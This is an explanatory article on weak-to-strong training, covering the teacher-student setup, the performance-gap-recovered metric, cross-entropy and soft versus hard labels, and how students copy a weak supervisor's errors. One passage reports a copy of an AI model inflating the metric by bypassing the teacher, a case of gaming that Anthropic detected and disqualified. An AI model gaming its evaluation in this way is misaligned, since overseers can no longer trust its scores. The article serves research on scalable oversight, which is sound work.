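# Cross-entropy and alternative losses for training strong language models on weak labels

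## Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

In weak-to-strong training, a capable model (the student, or strong model) learns a task from labels produced by a less capable model (the teacher, or weak supervisor). Some of the labels are wrong, but researchers hope the student will still end up better at the task than its teacher. They use this setup mainly as a small-scale stand-in for a problem they expect to face later, when humans must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. What the student learns depends partly on the loss function, which measures the mismatch between the student's output and the label. Training adjusts the student to reduce this mismatch. Cross-entropy is the usual loss, and researchers have proposed several alternatives.

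In pretraining, a developer trains a language model to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. The resulting base model can continue a text plausibly and has learned a good deal about language, facts and code, but it does not readily follow instructions. Fine-tuning is a much shorter round of further training on examples of a particular task, each of which pairs an input with a label. It starts from the pretrained model's weights, so it can draw on what the model has already learned. In weak-to-strong training, the student's strength comes from pretraining, and the flawed labels are used only in fine-tuning.

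### A small model in place of the human

Much of the training signal for today's assistants comes from human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare a model's responses, and developers train the model towards the kind they prefer. The method works as long as raters can tell good behaviour from bad. If an assistant wrote a million lines of complex code, raters probably could not judge whether the code did what the user wanted or was safe to run.

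*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) proposed a way to study how humans might supervise systems they cannot fully check, before such systems arrive. A small model takes the place of the human, and a large model takes the place of the system. People already have the right answers to the tasks, so an experimenter can measure how well the large model does. The experiment needs no human raters and works with any pair of models of unequal ability.

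Training on a weaker model's labels could work because the student may already have the relevant abilities from pretraining. A model that can write complicated code should, on this view, also represent in some form whether a piece of code follows the user's instructions. The teacher's labels then only have to indicate which of the student's existing abilities the task calls for, and labels with many errors might still do that. However, training rewards the student for reproducing the labels, so it may learn to reproduce the errors too.

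### Teacher, student and strong ceiling

The standard experiment involves three fine-tuned models. The teacher is a small pretrained model fine-tuned on true labels, also called ground truth. It then predicts labels for examples it was not trained on, and these predictions are the weak labels. The student is a large base model fine-tuned on those examples with the weak labels. The strong ceiling is the same large base model fine-tuned on true labels instead. Its score estimates how well the student could do with true labels.

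For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues split each dataset in half, trained the teacher on one half and had it label the other. A model usually makes fewer errors on examples it has trained on, so the teacher's labels for its own training half would have overstated its ability. The researchers also kept related examples, such as several answers to one question, in the same half.

All the models in that study were base models from the GPT-4 family, with the same general architecture and pretraining data. The largest used roughly ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The phrase "GPT-2-level teacher", common in discussions of the paper, refers to a small model in this series, not to the GPT-2 that OpenAI released.

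The team checked its students against true labels many times while developing its methods, even though nobody would have true labels for the student's task in the situation the experiment imitates. The methods may therefore be tuned to the test, which would make the scores less trustworthy. To limit this risk, the team kept the largest model and about half of the language datasets out of development.

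The simplest version of the procedure, naive fine-tuning, trains the strong model on the weak labels using only standard cross-entropy. In the OpenAI experiments, students trained this way nearly always outperformed their teachers, but they usually fell well short of the same strong models trained on ground-truth labels.

### Soft and hard labels

Suppose a teacher judges whether a proposed answer to a science problem is correct, and gives a probability of 0.7 to "yes" and 0.3 to "no". The soft label is the full distribution, (0.7, 0.3). The hard label is just "yes", the more probable class, and would be the same if the teacher had given "yes" 0.51 or 0.99. If the proposed answer is wrong, both labels train the student to favor the wrong class, but the soft label still gives "no" a probability of 0.3.

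That doubt is informative only if the teacher's probabilities are related to how often it is right. Burns and colleagues found that the weak labels in their OpenAI experiments were typically well calibrated, meaning that when a teacher gives a class a probability of 0.7, that class is correct about 70% of the time.

When the labels are text, hard and soft labels differ more. A hard label is one string, while a soft label would need the teacher's probabilities over every possible continuation, or at least over every next token (a word or fragment of a word) at each step.

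### Three families of tasks

The largest group of tasks in the study is 22 language datasets covering ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment, inference from one sentence to another, and other topics. The team converted all of them to binary classification. A multiple-choice question, for instance, became several examples, each pairing the question with one candidate answer to be classified as right or wrong. The team also balanced the two classes, so random guessing scores 50%. To get probabilities from a language model, the team replaced its final layer, which normally scores every token in the vocabulary, with one that has two outputs.

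Chess puzzles test whether the effect extends to generated text. The input is the list of moves that led to a position, and the student has to write the best next move in chess notation. The weak label is the move that the teacher writes at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most likely next token. The label therefore doesn't show how close the teacher came to choosing another move. The teacher trained on 50,000 puzzles and the student on another 50,000, with 5,000 more for testing. The models had already seen games between fairly strong players in pretraining, but the moves played in those games are often not the best ones.

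The last family, reward modelling, comes closest to the practice that motivated the work. A reward model predicts which of two responses to a user a human rater would prefer, and developers use its predictions to train an assistant. Here the teacher gives each response a score, and the weak label is the probability that the second response is better:

p = σ(score of second response − score of first response), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

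The sigmoid function σ converts any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. If the teacher scores the first response 1.0 and the second 1.8, the difference is 0.8 and the soft label is about 0.69 in favour of the second. The team measured only how often the student picked the response that humans had preferred. It did not train an assistant with the resulting reward model, so the experiments do not show how well the reward model would hold up once another system optimised against it.

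The families also differ in how long the student trains and whether training stops early. This matters when comparing losses, because a student that trains longer has more opportunity to fit its teacher's mistakes.

| Task family | Student's output | Weak label | Passes over the data | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Probabilities for two classes | Soft: the teacher's class probabilities | 2 | Yes, by accuracy on held-out weak labels |
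| Chess puzzles | A move, written as text | Hard: the teacher's likeliest move | 5 | No |
| Reward modelling | A score for each response | Soft: probability that the second response is better | 1 | No |

### Performance gap recovered

Raw accuracy is hard to compare across tasks, since a score of 70% may be excellent on one dataset and poor on another. Burns and colleagues therefore reported the performance gap recovered, or PGR, the share of the distance between teacher and ceiling that the student covers:

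PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If a teacher has 60% accuracy, its student has 70% and the strong ceiling is 85%, the student has gained 10 of a possible 25 points, so its PGR is 10/25 = 0.4. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means training on weak labels worked as well as training on true ones. PGR is negative if the student does worse than the teacher. It can also exceed 1, because the ceiling is the result of one training run on true labels and isn't a mathematical limit.

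Because PGR is a ratio, it becomes unstable when the teacher and ceiling accuracies are close. With a teacher at 60% and a ceiling at 62%, a one-point error in measuring the student's accuracy changes the PGR by 0.5. PGR also doesn't measure how the student behaves on individual examples. A student with a PGR of 0 may have copied its teacher exactly, or it may have corrected some of the teacher's errors and introduced an equal number of new ones.

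A high PGR also doesn't prove that the student learned from the weak labels. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a project in which nine copies of the model Claude Opus 4.6 searched for training methods that would raise PGR. On a mathematics task, one copy found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it had the strong model choose that answer and bypassed the teacher. Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries, but could not have done so from the score alone. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the project's technical account by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, keeps the three-model design but uses much smaller, openly available models (a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion). It adds a second test set from different sources to check whether gains hold on other data.

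### Where the analogy is weakest

Burns and colleagues named two ways their experiment differs from the situation it represents, and both could make the results look better than they should.

One difference between the experiment and future training is imitation saliency, or how easily the student can learn its teacher's mistakes. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because developers train them on human writing. Given human labels, such a student could easily learn to output what a human would answer instead of what is true. The students in the experiment had no comparable practice at predicting small language models, so imitation came less naturally to them. To test the effect of making imitation extremely easy, the researchers added a sentence to each prompt that gave the teacher's label. The average PGR of naive fine-tuning fell from around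 0.2 to roughly zero. Real human errors will be harder to predict than a label printed in the prompt, so this test is a pessimistic extreme. Even so, it indicates that the outcome depends heavily on imitation saliency.

The other disanalogy is pretraining leakage. The students were pretrained on a large amount of human writing, which very likely included questions much like those in the test sets, along with their answers. Eliciting an ability that people demonstrate in the pretraining data may be easier than eliciting one that no person has. An experiment with images tested whether the effect depends on such exposure. The teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 with 56.6% test accuracy. The students were simple classifiers on top of DINO models, which had been trained on images without category labels. The larger student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of about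 0.42, and a smaller student had a PGR of about 0.58. Label leakage therefore cannot be the whole explanation, at least in vision. How much it contributes on the language tasks remains unknown, because nobody can remove the relevant text from a model already trained on it.

### What the loss rewards and what the experimenter wants

Other researchers quickly adopted the design. In *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), OpenAI released code for it and announced a $10 million grant programme for research on aligning superhuman systems. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) calls the phenomenon a "workhorse" for studying imperfect supervision. The phenomenon is still a theoretical puzzle, and *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes it as counterintuitive that a student trained explicitly to fit its teacher's labels does more than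 imitate them.

Cross-entropy is lowest when the student's predictions match the teacher's, but a student that matched its teacher on every input would have a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0. To beat the teacher, the student has to differ from it on some answers. On a binary task, each difference either corrects an error or introduces one. A teacher with 60% accuracy gets 40 of every 100 test questions wrong. To reach 70%, the student has to correct ten more of those 40 answers than it gets wrong among the 60 the teacher got right, and the labels don't show which of the teacher's answers are wrong. The aim of a replacement loss is to make the student differ from the teacher more often where the teacher is wrong, without doing the same where the teacher is right.

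## Why cross-entropy is the default loss

Experimenters judge a student by its accuracy, but accuracy is a poor training objective because training relies on gradients. Each step requires an estimate of how the loss would change if each of the model's weights changed slightly. A slight change might move the student's probability for "yes" from 0.62 to 0.63, which doesn't change its answer or its accuracy. Grosse explains in *Training a Classifier*, a set of university lecture notes, that the gradient of the classification error is zero almost everywhere. Developers therefore train on a surrogate loss that varies smoothly with the student's probabilities, usually cross-entropy for classifiers and language models.

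### The loss on a single example

For a yes/no question, let p be the probability that the student gives to "yes" and q the probability that the label gives to it. The cross-entropy is

L = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p),

with natural logarithms. With more than two classes, it is the sum of −q_k log p_k over every class k. A hard label puts all its probability on one class, so only one term remains: minus the logarithm of the student's probability for that class. This is 0 if the student gives the class a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0.

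Suppose the true answer to a question is "yes", but the teacher gives "yes" a probability of only 0.30. A student that correctly answers "yes" with a probability of 0.95 has a loss of 0.015 + 2.097, or about 2.11. Nearly all of this loss comes from the term for "no", to which the teacher gives 0.70 and the student only 0.05. A more hesitant student, which gives "yes" a probability of 0.55, also answers correctly but has a loss of only 0.74. The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the student copies the teacher's probability of 0.30 and therefore answers "no".

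### Maximum likelihood and forward KL

With hard labels, minimising cross-entropy is the same as maximum likelihood, the standard statistical method of choosing the model under which the observed data are most probable. Suppose a student assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 to the labels of three independent examples. The probability of all three labels is the product, 0.36. The three losses are 0.105, 0.223 and 0.693, and their sum is 1.02, which is −log 0.36. The student with the lowest total loss is therefore the one that makes the labels most probable.

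Maximum likelihood also justifies squared error, but for outputs that are numbers with Gaussian noise around the model's prediction (UCLA LabX's study notes, *Deep Feedforward Networks*). Yes/no labels do not fit that description. In weak-to-strong training, the data are the teacher's labels, so maximum likelihood picks the student that best predicts the teacher's answers, whether or not those answers are correct.

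For soft labels, a little algebra splits cross-entropy into two parts:

cross-entropy(q, p) = H(q) + KL(q, p).

H(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q) is the entropy of the label, which measures how uncertain the label is. KL(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's distribution is from the label's. It is zero only when the two match. In the example, the entropy is 0.61, so the divergence is 1.50 for the confident student and 0.13 for the hesitant one.

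The teacher does not change while the student trains, so its entropy is constant and does not affect the gradient. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) and *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) both use this fact to extend results about the divergence to cross-entropy. The divergence here is the forward KL, which puts the teacher's distribution first. Swapping the two distributions gives the reverse KL, which is a different loss because the divergence is not symmetric. The teacher's entropy does affect how to read a training curve, because a perfect fit on this example has a loss of 0.61, whereas a perfect fit to a hard label has a loss of 0.

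### Proper scoring rules

A good loss for probabilities should not reward the student for overstating or understating its confidence. Statisticians studied the same requirement for people who forecast probabilities, such as weather forecasters. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters maximise their expected score by stating the distribution that the outcome comes from. The rule is strictly proper if every other forecast has a lower expected score. Cross-entropy is the negative of the logarithmic score, which is strictly proper.

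Suppose the student cannot tell 100 examples apart, so it gives each the same probability p of being "yes", and 70 of them are labelled "yes". The average cross-entropy is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.7, the actual frequency. The average absolute error is 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p, which is lowest at p = 1, so minimising it pushes the student towards certainty. This happens because minimising absolute error yields the median of the labels, according to teaching slides from IIT Kharagpur, and the median of 70 ones and 30 zeros is one.

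Squared error is also strictly proper, and forecasters use both rules. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the forecasting tournament Good Judgement Open uses the Brier score, which is a squared error, while Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. Propriety therefore explains why a student's probabilities can be meaningful after training, but not why people prefer cross-entropy to squared error.

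Cross-entropy also does not protect against a bad teacher. The loss is lowest when the model's predictions match the true conditional distribution of the labels, meaning how often the teacher would give each answer to inputs of that kind. Burns and colleagues note that with infinite training data, naive fitting should therefore end in perfect imitation of the teacher.

### A gradient of p − q

The practical case for cross-entropy rests mostly on its gradient. A neural network does not output a probability directly. It outputs a logit z, which can be any number, and the sigmoid function converts this into p = σ(z). Training has to change z, so what matters is how fast the loss changes with z:

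- the slope of the loss with respect to p is (p − q) / (p(1 − p));
- the slope of p with respect to z is p(1 − p);
- their product, the slope of the loss with respect to z, is p − q.

The factor p(1 − p) cancels, so the gradient is the student's probability minus the label's. With several classes, the gradient on class k's logit is likewise p_k − q_k. Training lowers a logit when its gradient is positive, and a larger gradient lowers it more.

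In the running example, the gradient is 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65 for the confident student and 0.55 − 0.30 = 0.25 for the hesitant one. Cross-entropy therefore gives the larger gradient to the student that is more confident in the right answer. If the experimenter hardens the teacher's label to "no", so that q = 0, the gradients rise to 0.95 and 0.55.

A larger gradient does not necessarily change the answer, because the confident student's logit is also further from zero, at 2.94 compared with 0.20 for the hesitant student. If one training step subtracted exactly the soft-label gradient from each logit, the confident student's probability would drop to 0.91, and the hesitant student's would drop to 0.49, changing its answer to "no". In a real network, the step changes weights that all examples share, so the logits do not move by exactly these amounts, but the hesitant student is still closer to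 switching.

For squared error on the probabilities, (p − q)², the extra factor p(1 − p) does not cancel. The gradient on the logit is 2(p − q)p(1 − p), which is close to zero whenever p is close to 0 or 1. Suppose the label is a correct "yes" and the student gives "yes" a probability of only 0.01. The size of the gradient is 0.99 with cross-entropy and about 0.02 with squared error, so a student that is confidently wrong learns very slowly with squared error. The slides from IIT Kharagpur give such vanishing gradients as a reason cross-entropy is popular even with people who do not need an estimate of the full distribution.

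| Loss and label (true answer "yes") | Gradient at p = 0.95 | Gradient at p = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, soft label q = 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Cross-entropy, hard label "no" | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Squared error, soft label q = 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Squared error, hard label "no" | 0.09 | 0.27 |

The fading gradient of squared error helps when the label is wrong. It pulls the confident student toward the wrong label about half as hard as the hesitant one, whereas cross-entropy pulls the confident student harder. Neither loss contains any information about which labels are wrong, so a loss that makes confident mistakes easy to correct also makes confident correct answers easy to spoil.

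Cross-entropy is also convex for a linear classifier, a model whose logit is a weighted sum of fixed features. The second derivative of the loss with respect to the logit is p(1 − p), which is never negative, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. Squared error lacks this guarantee because, when the label is "no", its second derivative becomes negative once p exceeds two thirds.

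Convexity is relevant to the weak-to-strong experiments in which Burns and colleagues froze both models and trained only new linear classifiers on top. Fine-tuning the whole network is not a convex problem under either loss. The trends with linear classifiers resembled those of full fine-tuning, and the runs were much faster, so the team used them to try out methods.

### The same loss in pretraining

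A language model has already trained on cross-entropy before fine-tuning begins. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The label is the token that comes next, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Each text supplies only hard labels, but texts with similar openings continue in different ways. If one word follows a phrase in 95 documents and another follows it in five, the model minimises its loss by giving the two words probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05.

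Fine-tuning for classification can continue from pretraining with little change. Burns and colleagues replaced the student's final layer with a two-output layer, whose starting weights they copied from the old layer's weights for the tokens "0" and "1". The student's first class probabilities therefore came from its pretrained next-token predictions, and training continued with the same cross-entropy loss.

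Researchers can also keep cross-entropy and change the labels rather than the loss. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes a method that smooths some of the weak labels and replaces others, then fine-tunes the student on the improved set with ordinary cross-entropy.

### Knowledge distillation

The closest precedent for training one model on another's predictions is knowledge distillation. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) used cross-entropy to train a small model on the class probabilities of a large network, or of several networks averaged together. They wanted the accuracy of the larger system in a model that needed little enough compute to deploy to many users.

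The main argument for soft labels in "Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" was that the probabilities of the wrong classes contain useful information. A good image classifier may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but that is still many times the probability it gives to a carrot. The hard label "BMW" doesn't show which mistakes would be more reasonable.

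Such tiny probabilities barely affect the loss, so Hinton and colleagues enlarged them by dividing every logit by a number T, the temperature, before converting the logits into probabilities. Suppose the large model's logits are 10 for "BMW", 4 for "garbage truck" and 0 for "carrot". At T = 1, the probabilities are 0.9975, 0.0025 and 0.00005. At T = 5, they are 0.70, 0.21 and 0.09, so the ranking of the wrong classes meaningfully affects training. The small model is trained at the same raised temperature, then used at T = 1.

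On handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors. A small network made 146 when it trained on true labels alone, and 74 when it also had to match the large network's soft labels. The researchers then removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they raised the network's bias for that class (a constant added to the logit), it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned about 3s only from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network gave to images of other digits.

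Soft labels also reduced overfitting in a speech recogniser. When trained on only 3% of the data, the recogniser classified 44.5% of audio frames correctly with hard labels and 57.0% with soft ones. Training on all the data with hard labels gave 58.9%. However, the soft labels came from a network trained on the full dataset, so they carried some of what it had learned from the other 97%.

Soft labels can help even with only two classes, when there is no ranking of wrong answers to pass on. Mandal, Lin and Srikant (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Soft-Label vs Hard-Label Training in Neural Networks*, trained networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was greater than 4. A student with four hidden neurons reached 88.84% accuracy on true hard labels and 95.62% on soft labels from a teacher with 512 hidden neurons, whose own accuracy was 98.34%. With eight hidden neurons, the gap was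 much smaller, with 95.77% on hard labels and 96.58% on soft labels. Soft labels also helped less on an easier version of the task that left out digits people often confuse, such as 1 and 7.

Under cross-entropy, a hard label has no finite target. The loss on the label "no" keeps falling as the logit heads towards minus infinity, so the weights can always improve the fit by growing. With a soft label of 0.30, the loss is lowest at a logit of −0.85, and moving past that point makes the fit worse. In Mandal and colleagues' theory of two-layer networks, the weights accordingly need to move less from their starting values with soft labels. For classes separated by a margin γ and a target error ε, the number of neurons sufficient for training grows as 1/(γ²ε) with soft labels and as 1/γ⁴ with hard ones, ignoring logarithmic factors. Soft labels therefore have the advantage when the classes are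 hard to separate.

### When the teacher is the weaker model

In distillation, the student is meant to match its teacher. The small digit network was a success because it made 74 errors, close to the large network's 67. Imitating the teacher that closely would be a failure in weak-to-strong training, where the student is meant to outperform its teacher.

A weak teacher's probabilities are also less reliable. Yao and colleagues give the example of a cat photograph, for which a strong teacher might rank "tiger" above "dog" because cats look more like tigers. A weak teacher may not have learned this, so its ranking of the wrong classes could be little better than noise. Forward KL still trains the student to fit that noise. If the teacher gives a class a probability of 0.10, the student's loss includes −0.10 log p, where p is the student's probability for that class, and this term rises without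 limit as p approaches zero. The student therefore has to keep some probability on every class to which the teacher assigns any.

This objection is strongest on tasks with many classes. On yes/no questions, the soft label adds only the teacher's degree of doubt, and the theory for binary tasks assumes that this doubt is very reliable. The proof by Mandal and colleagues assumes that the soft label for every training example is on the correct side of 0.5 by a margin. The label in the running example violates that assumption, as does every other label that a weak teacher gets wrong.

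In distillation, Hinton and colleagues found that when they knew the correct labels, adding a second cross-entropy term for those labels improved the results significantly, usually with a much lower weight than the soft-label term. This remedy is not available to a student trained without true labels.

Still, soft labels can be useful even when they contain little knowledge. Label smoothing, a common training technique, makes soft labels by mixing a little uniform noise into hard ones. The noise carries no information about how the classes are related, yet label smoothing improves both accuracy on new data and calibration, according to *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes* (2025). *Learning From Biased Soft Labels* (2023) reports that even heavily biased soft labels can train a good student, though students in its experiments performed worse as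 the labels got worse.

### Soft or hard weak labels

For comparison, suppose a well-calibrated teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.30 on each of 100 questions. "Yes" is then the right answer to about 30 of them, including the question in the running example.

The first case is a student that cannot tell these questions apart and gives them all the same probability p. With soft labels, its gradient is p − 0.30 on every question, which equals the average gradient from true labels. Soft labels are slightly better than true ones in that the gradient does not vary from question to question, and Hinton and colleagues mention this lower variance as an advantage in distillation. Hard labels would be "no" for all 100 questions and would push p towards 0, making the student overconfident.

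A strong student, however, may well be able to tell the questions apart. Suppose it gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 on the 30 questions where "yes" is correct and 0.05 on the other 70. Its average cross-entropy against the true labels is 0.05, compared with 0.61 for a student that gives "yes" a probability of 0.30 on every question. Against the teacher's soft labels, the strong student's loss is 1.29 and the other student's is still 0.61. Training on these labels therefore favours the student that knows less, even though the teacher is perfectly calibrated.

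Soft labels pull the strong student away from the truth on all 100 questions. The force is 0.65 on the 30 questions the teacher gets wrong and 0.25 on the 70 it gets right, where the student is also right but more certain than the teacher. Hard labels pull with a force of 0.95 on the 30 but have almost no effect on the 70. A student that fits either kind of label completely answers "no" every time and gets 70 questions right, the same as the teacher.

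Calibration thus helps but is not enough, which agrees with the theory in *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025). Its bounds on the student's error imply that the teacher should be both accurate and well calibrated, and that the student should stop training before it overfits the weak labels.

Computer vision experiments disagree on whether hard or soft labels work better. In pseudo-labelling, developers train on a model's predictions for unlabelled images. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) finds that hard labels are the dominant choice, partly because they push examples further from the decision boundary, while soft labels give weaker gradients. Some of the work it covers got better results with soft labels. *Humble Teachers Teach Better Students for Semi-Supervised Object Detection* (2021) reports a clear advantage for soft labels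 when only 10% of the training images had human labels. As training went on, accuracy kept rising with soft labels but declined with hard ones. These studies also had some true labels to train on, and their teachers were not much weaker than their students, so the results may not apply to weak-to-strong training.

The main results of Burns and colleagues cannot settle the question, because the kind of label changed with the task. As the student got larger, the performance gap recovered rose on the language datasets, which used soft labels, and fell on the chess puzzles, which used hard labels. The chess students also differed in output format and training length, so any of these differences could be responsible.

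## What cross-entropy does with a weak teacher's errors

Students trained with cross-entropy usually outperform their teachers, although with unlimited data they should become copies of them. They avoid copying some of the teachers' errors because they train on limited data for a limited time, and because pretraining has made some patterns much easier for them to learn than others.

### How much naive fine-tuning recovers

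In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, the gain from naive fine-tuning differed greatly between the three families of tasks.

Results were best on the language datasets. PGR was above 0.2 even when the student was pretrained with many orders of magnitude more compute than the teacher, and it was often above 0.5 for the largest students. PGR rose with the sizes of both the teacher and the student. The median PGR for the smallest teacher paired with the largest student was about 0.25.

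On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the smallest teachers and could exceed 0.4 when teacher and student were close in size. For a given teacher, a larger student recovered less of the gap. Some large students with very weak teachers found the best move less often than the same model did before any fine-tuning. PGR doesn't measure this drop because it compares the student only with its teacher and its ceiling, so a student can have a positive PGR even though the weak labels made it worse at the task.

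Since the chess results were better when the gap between teacher and student was small, the team also worked up to the largest student in three steps, using each trained model to label puzzles for the next larger one. This raised PGR on chess, but in early tests it gave only small gains on the language tasks and none on reward modelling.

Reward modelling had the weakest results. Students usually recovered about 0.1 of the gap and almost never more than 0.2, even when the teacher was only slightly smaller than the student. Burns and colleagues listed the difference between the language tasks and reward modelling as an open question.

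### Accuracy that rises and then falls

The team also tracked each student's accuracy on true labels during training. When teacher and student were close in size, accuracy typically rose throughout. When the gap was large, it often rose at first and then began to fall well before the student had seen all the training examples once. Ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises particular examples, cannot explain a decline this early, because the student had not yet seen any example twice. The student was apparently learning patterns in the teacher's errors that carried over to other questions.

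To estimate how much this hurt performance, the researchers found the point in each run where accuracy on true labels was highest. Stopping there instead of at the end of training raised PGR by about 0.05 on reward modelling and 0.15 on the language tasks. This isn't a usable training method because it needs the true labels. The gain is also slightly overstated because the researchers picked the best of many noisy measurements.

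An experimenter without true labels can stop training when accuracy on held-out weak labels peaks, as the team did in its main language experiments. That rule still fell about 0.10 short of the best stopping point. Held-out weak labels contain the same systematic errors as the training labels, so a student learning those errors still appears to be improving.

### Which errors the student copies

The student and teacher gave the same answer on a large share of test questions, often noticeably more than the teacher got right. When agreement is higher than the teacher's accuracy, the two must share some errors. Suppose a teacher answers 60 of 100 yes/no questions correctly. A student that answered all 100 correctly would agree with it on only 60. If the student instead answers 70 correctly and agrees with the teacher on 80, it must have repeated 25 of the teacher's 40 errors, corrected the other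 15, and got 5 questions wrong that the teacher got right.

Students may share their teachers' errors without imitating them, because a question that misleads a small model may also mislead a larger one trained on true labels. The decline in accuracy during training is harder to explain this way. Together, the shared errors and the decline are good evidence that students learned some of their teachers' errors from the labels.

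Larger students, however, repeated fewer of these errors than smaller ones. This is surprising because a larger model has more capacity to fit the labels. The trend was strongest on the questions the teacher got wrong, and it also held when the researchers measured fit by cross-entropy instead of by matching answers. Researchers had seen something similar in distillation, where student networks often fail to match their teacher's predictions even when they are large enough to do so.

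Burns and colleagues tried several general ways of making the labels harder to fit. Stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights), dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and restricting fine-tuning to low-rank changes in the weights did not help significantly. Adding random noise to the weak labels made students copy their teachers less closely, especially early in training, but did not improve their final accuracy. The researchers did not tune these methods thoroughly, so better versions might work, but the results suggest that a student needs to fit the errors less closely while fitting the correct labels just as closely. Adding the student's own predictions to the target reduced copying mainly on the teacher's mistakes.

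### Random and systematic errors

To see how the type of error matters, Burns and colleagues built teachers whose errors the student could copy perfectly. They extracted a mid-sized language model's internal representation of each question in SciQ, a dataset of science questions, as a long list of numbers, or features. Each teacher was a linear classifier that used only the first n features, with n ranging from 10 to 1,000. The student was a linear classifier that used all of them, so it could reproduce any teacher exactly by ignoring the extra features. The teachers trained on 10,000 questions and gave hard labels to another 13,000.

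These students did little better than their teachers, and they agreed with the teachers much more often than the teachers were correct. Agreement did not quite reach 100%, probably because the students trained on finite data with a light penalty on large weights.

The researchers then replaced each teacher's labels with true labels, flipping enough of them at random to match the teacher's accuracy. Now no feature predicted which labels were wrong. Students trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels themselves.

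For a third set of labels, the team combined both kinds of error by randomly flipping some of the labels from the teacher with 300 features. The student recovered roughly the accuracy this teacher had before the flips, so it averaged out the random noise but did not overcome the teacher's own errors.

In another experiment on three language datasets, the team flipped true labels according to different rules, matching the accuracy of a real weak teacher each time. One rule flipped the labels of the longest prompts, and another flipped those of the shortest. Other rules flipped the labels of questions on which the strong ceiling was least confident, or of those it answered correctly with the most confidence. PGR varied greatly between these equally accurate sets of labels.

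The type of error also changed the course of training. With a real teacher's labels, students often improved for a while and then started to learn the errors. When the errors were on the longest prompts, students learned them much faster. With random errors, accuracy often kept improving throughout training. Random errors are therefore an easy test for a training method, and Burns and colleagues warn that they are a poor model of the errors human supervisors make.

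### Why some errors average out

In the running example, the true answer is "yes" but the teacher gives "yes" a probability of only 0.30. Suppose the student's pretrained features make this question look much like nine others whose answer is also "yes". The teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.80 on each of those nine. If the student gives all ten questions the same probability of "yes", cross-entropy is lowest when that probability equals the average label, 0.75. The student then answers "yes" to all ten and corrects the teacher's error, although the loss doesn't identify which label is wrong.

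A student that can distinguish the tenth question from the other nine can lower its average loss by copying the error. Giving "yes" a probability of 0.80 on the nine questions and 0.30 on the tenth lowers the loss from 0.56 to 0.51. Learning what the ten questions have in common lowers it more, from 0.69 to 0.56, as the probability of "yes" moves from 0.50 to 0.75 on all ten.

The order of learning also helps. At a probability of 0.50, each of the nine questions pushes the shared logit up with a force of 0.30, while the tenth pushes it down with a force of 0.20. The student therefore tends to learn the common pattern first and learns the exception later, if it trains for long enough. This fits the rise and fall in accuracy in the OpenAI experiments and explains why stopping early can help.

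Averaging cannot help if the teacher makes the same mistake on all ten questions. If every label gives "yes" a probability of 0.30, the loss is lowest when the student does too, so it answers "no" every time. More data would not help either, because although random errors would average out more reliably, the systematic error would become easier to learn.

A real teacher is a fixed function that labels each input either correctly or incorrectly, so its errors are not literally random, and the usual theories of random label noise do not describe it (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024, *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*). Its errors can only look random to a particular student, when none of the features that student readily uses predicts them. This may partly explain why larger students copy the teacher less. A small model's mistakes may depend on quirks that a larger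 model does not conveniently represent, while the larger model represents the true concept better.

### When similar examples correct an error

Lang and colleagues worked out conditions under which a student must correct some of its teacher's errors. In their main example, the teacher labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", and negative if "horrible" appears more often. If the two words appear equally often, the teacher gives no label.

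A student whose only input is which words a review contains can copy this rule exactly. It gives "incredible" a large positive weight, "horrible" a large negative weight and every other word zero weight. It then fits all the weak labels perfectly, including the wrong ones. A student that starts from a pretrained representation of whole texts cannot copy the rule as easily, because reviews with similar meanings have similar representations even when they use different words.

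The theory describes this with neighbourhoods, which are sets of similar inputs such as paraphrases of the same review. It needs two properties:

- **Robustness** means that the student gives the same answer to a review and to its neighbours.
- **Expansion** means that correctly labelled reviews have enough neighbours among the wrongly labelled ones. With an expansion factor of c, any sufficiently large share u of the correctly labelled reviews has neighbours that make up more than c × u of the wrongly labelled ones.

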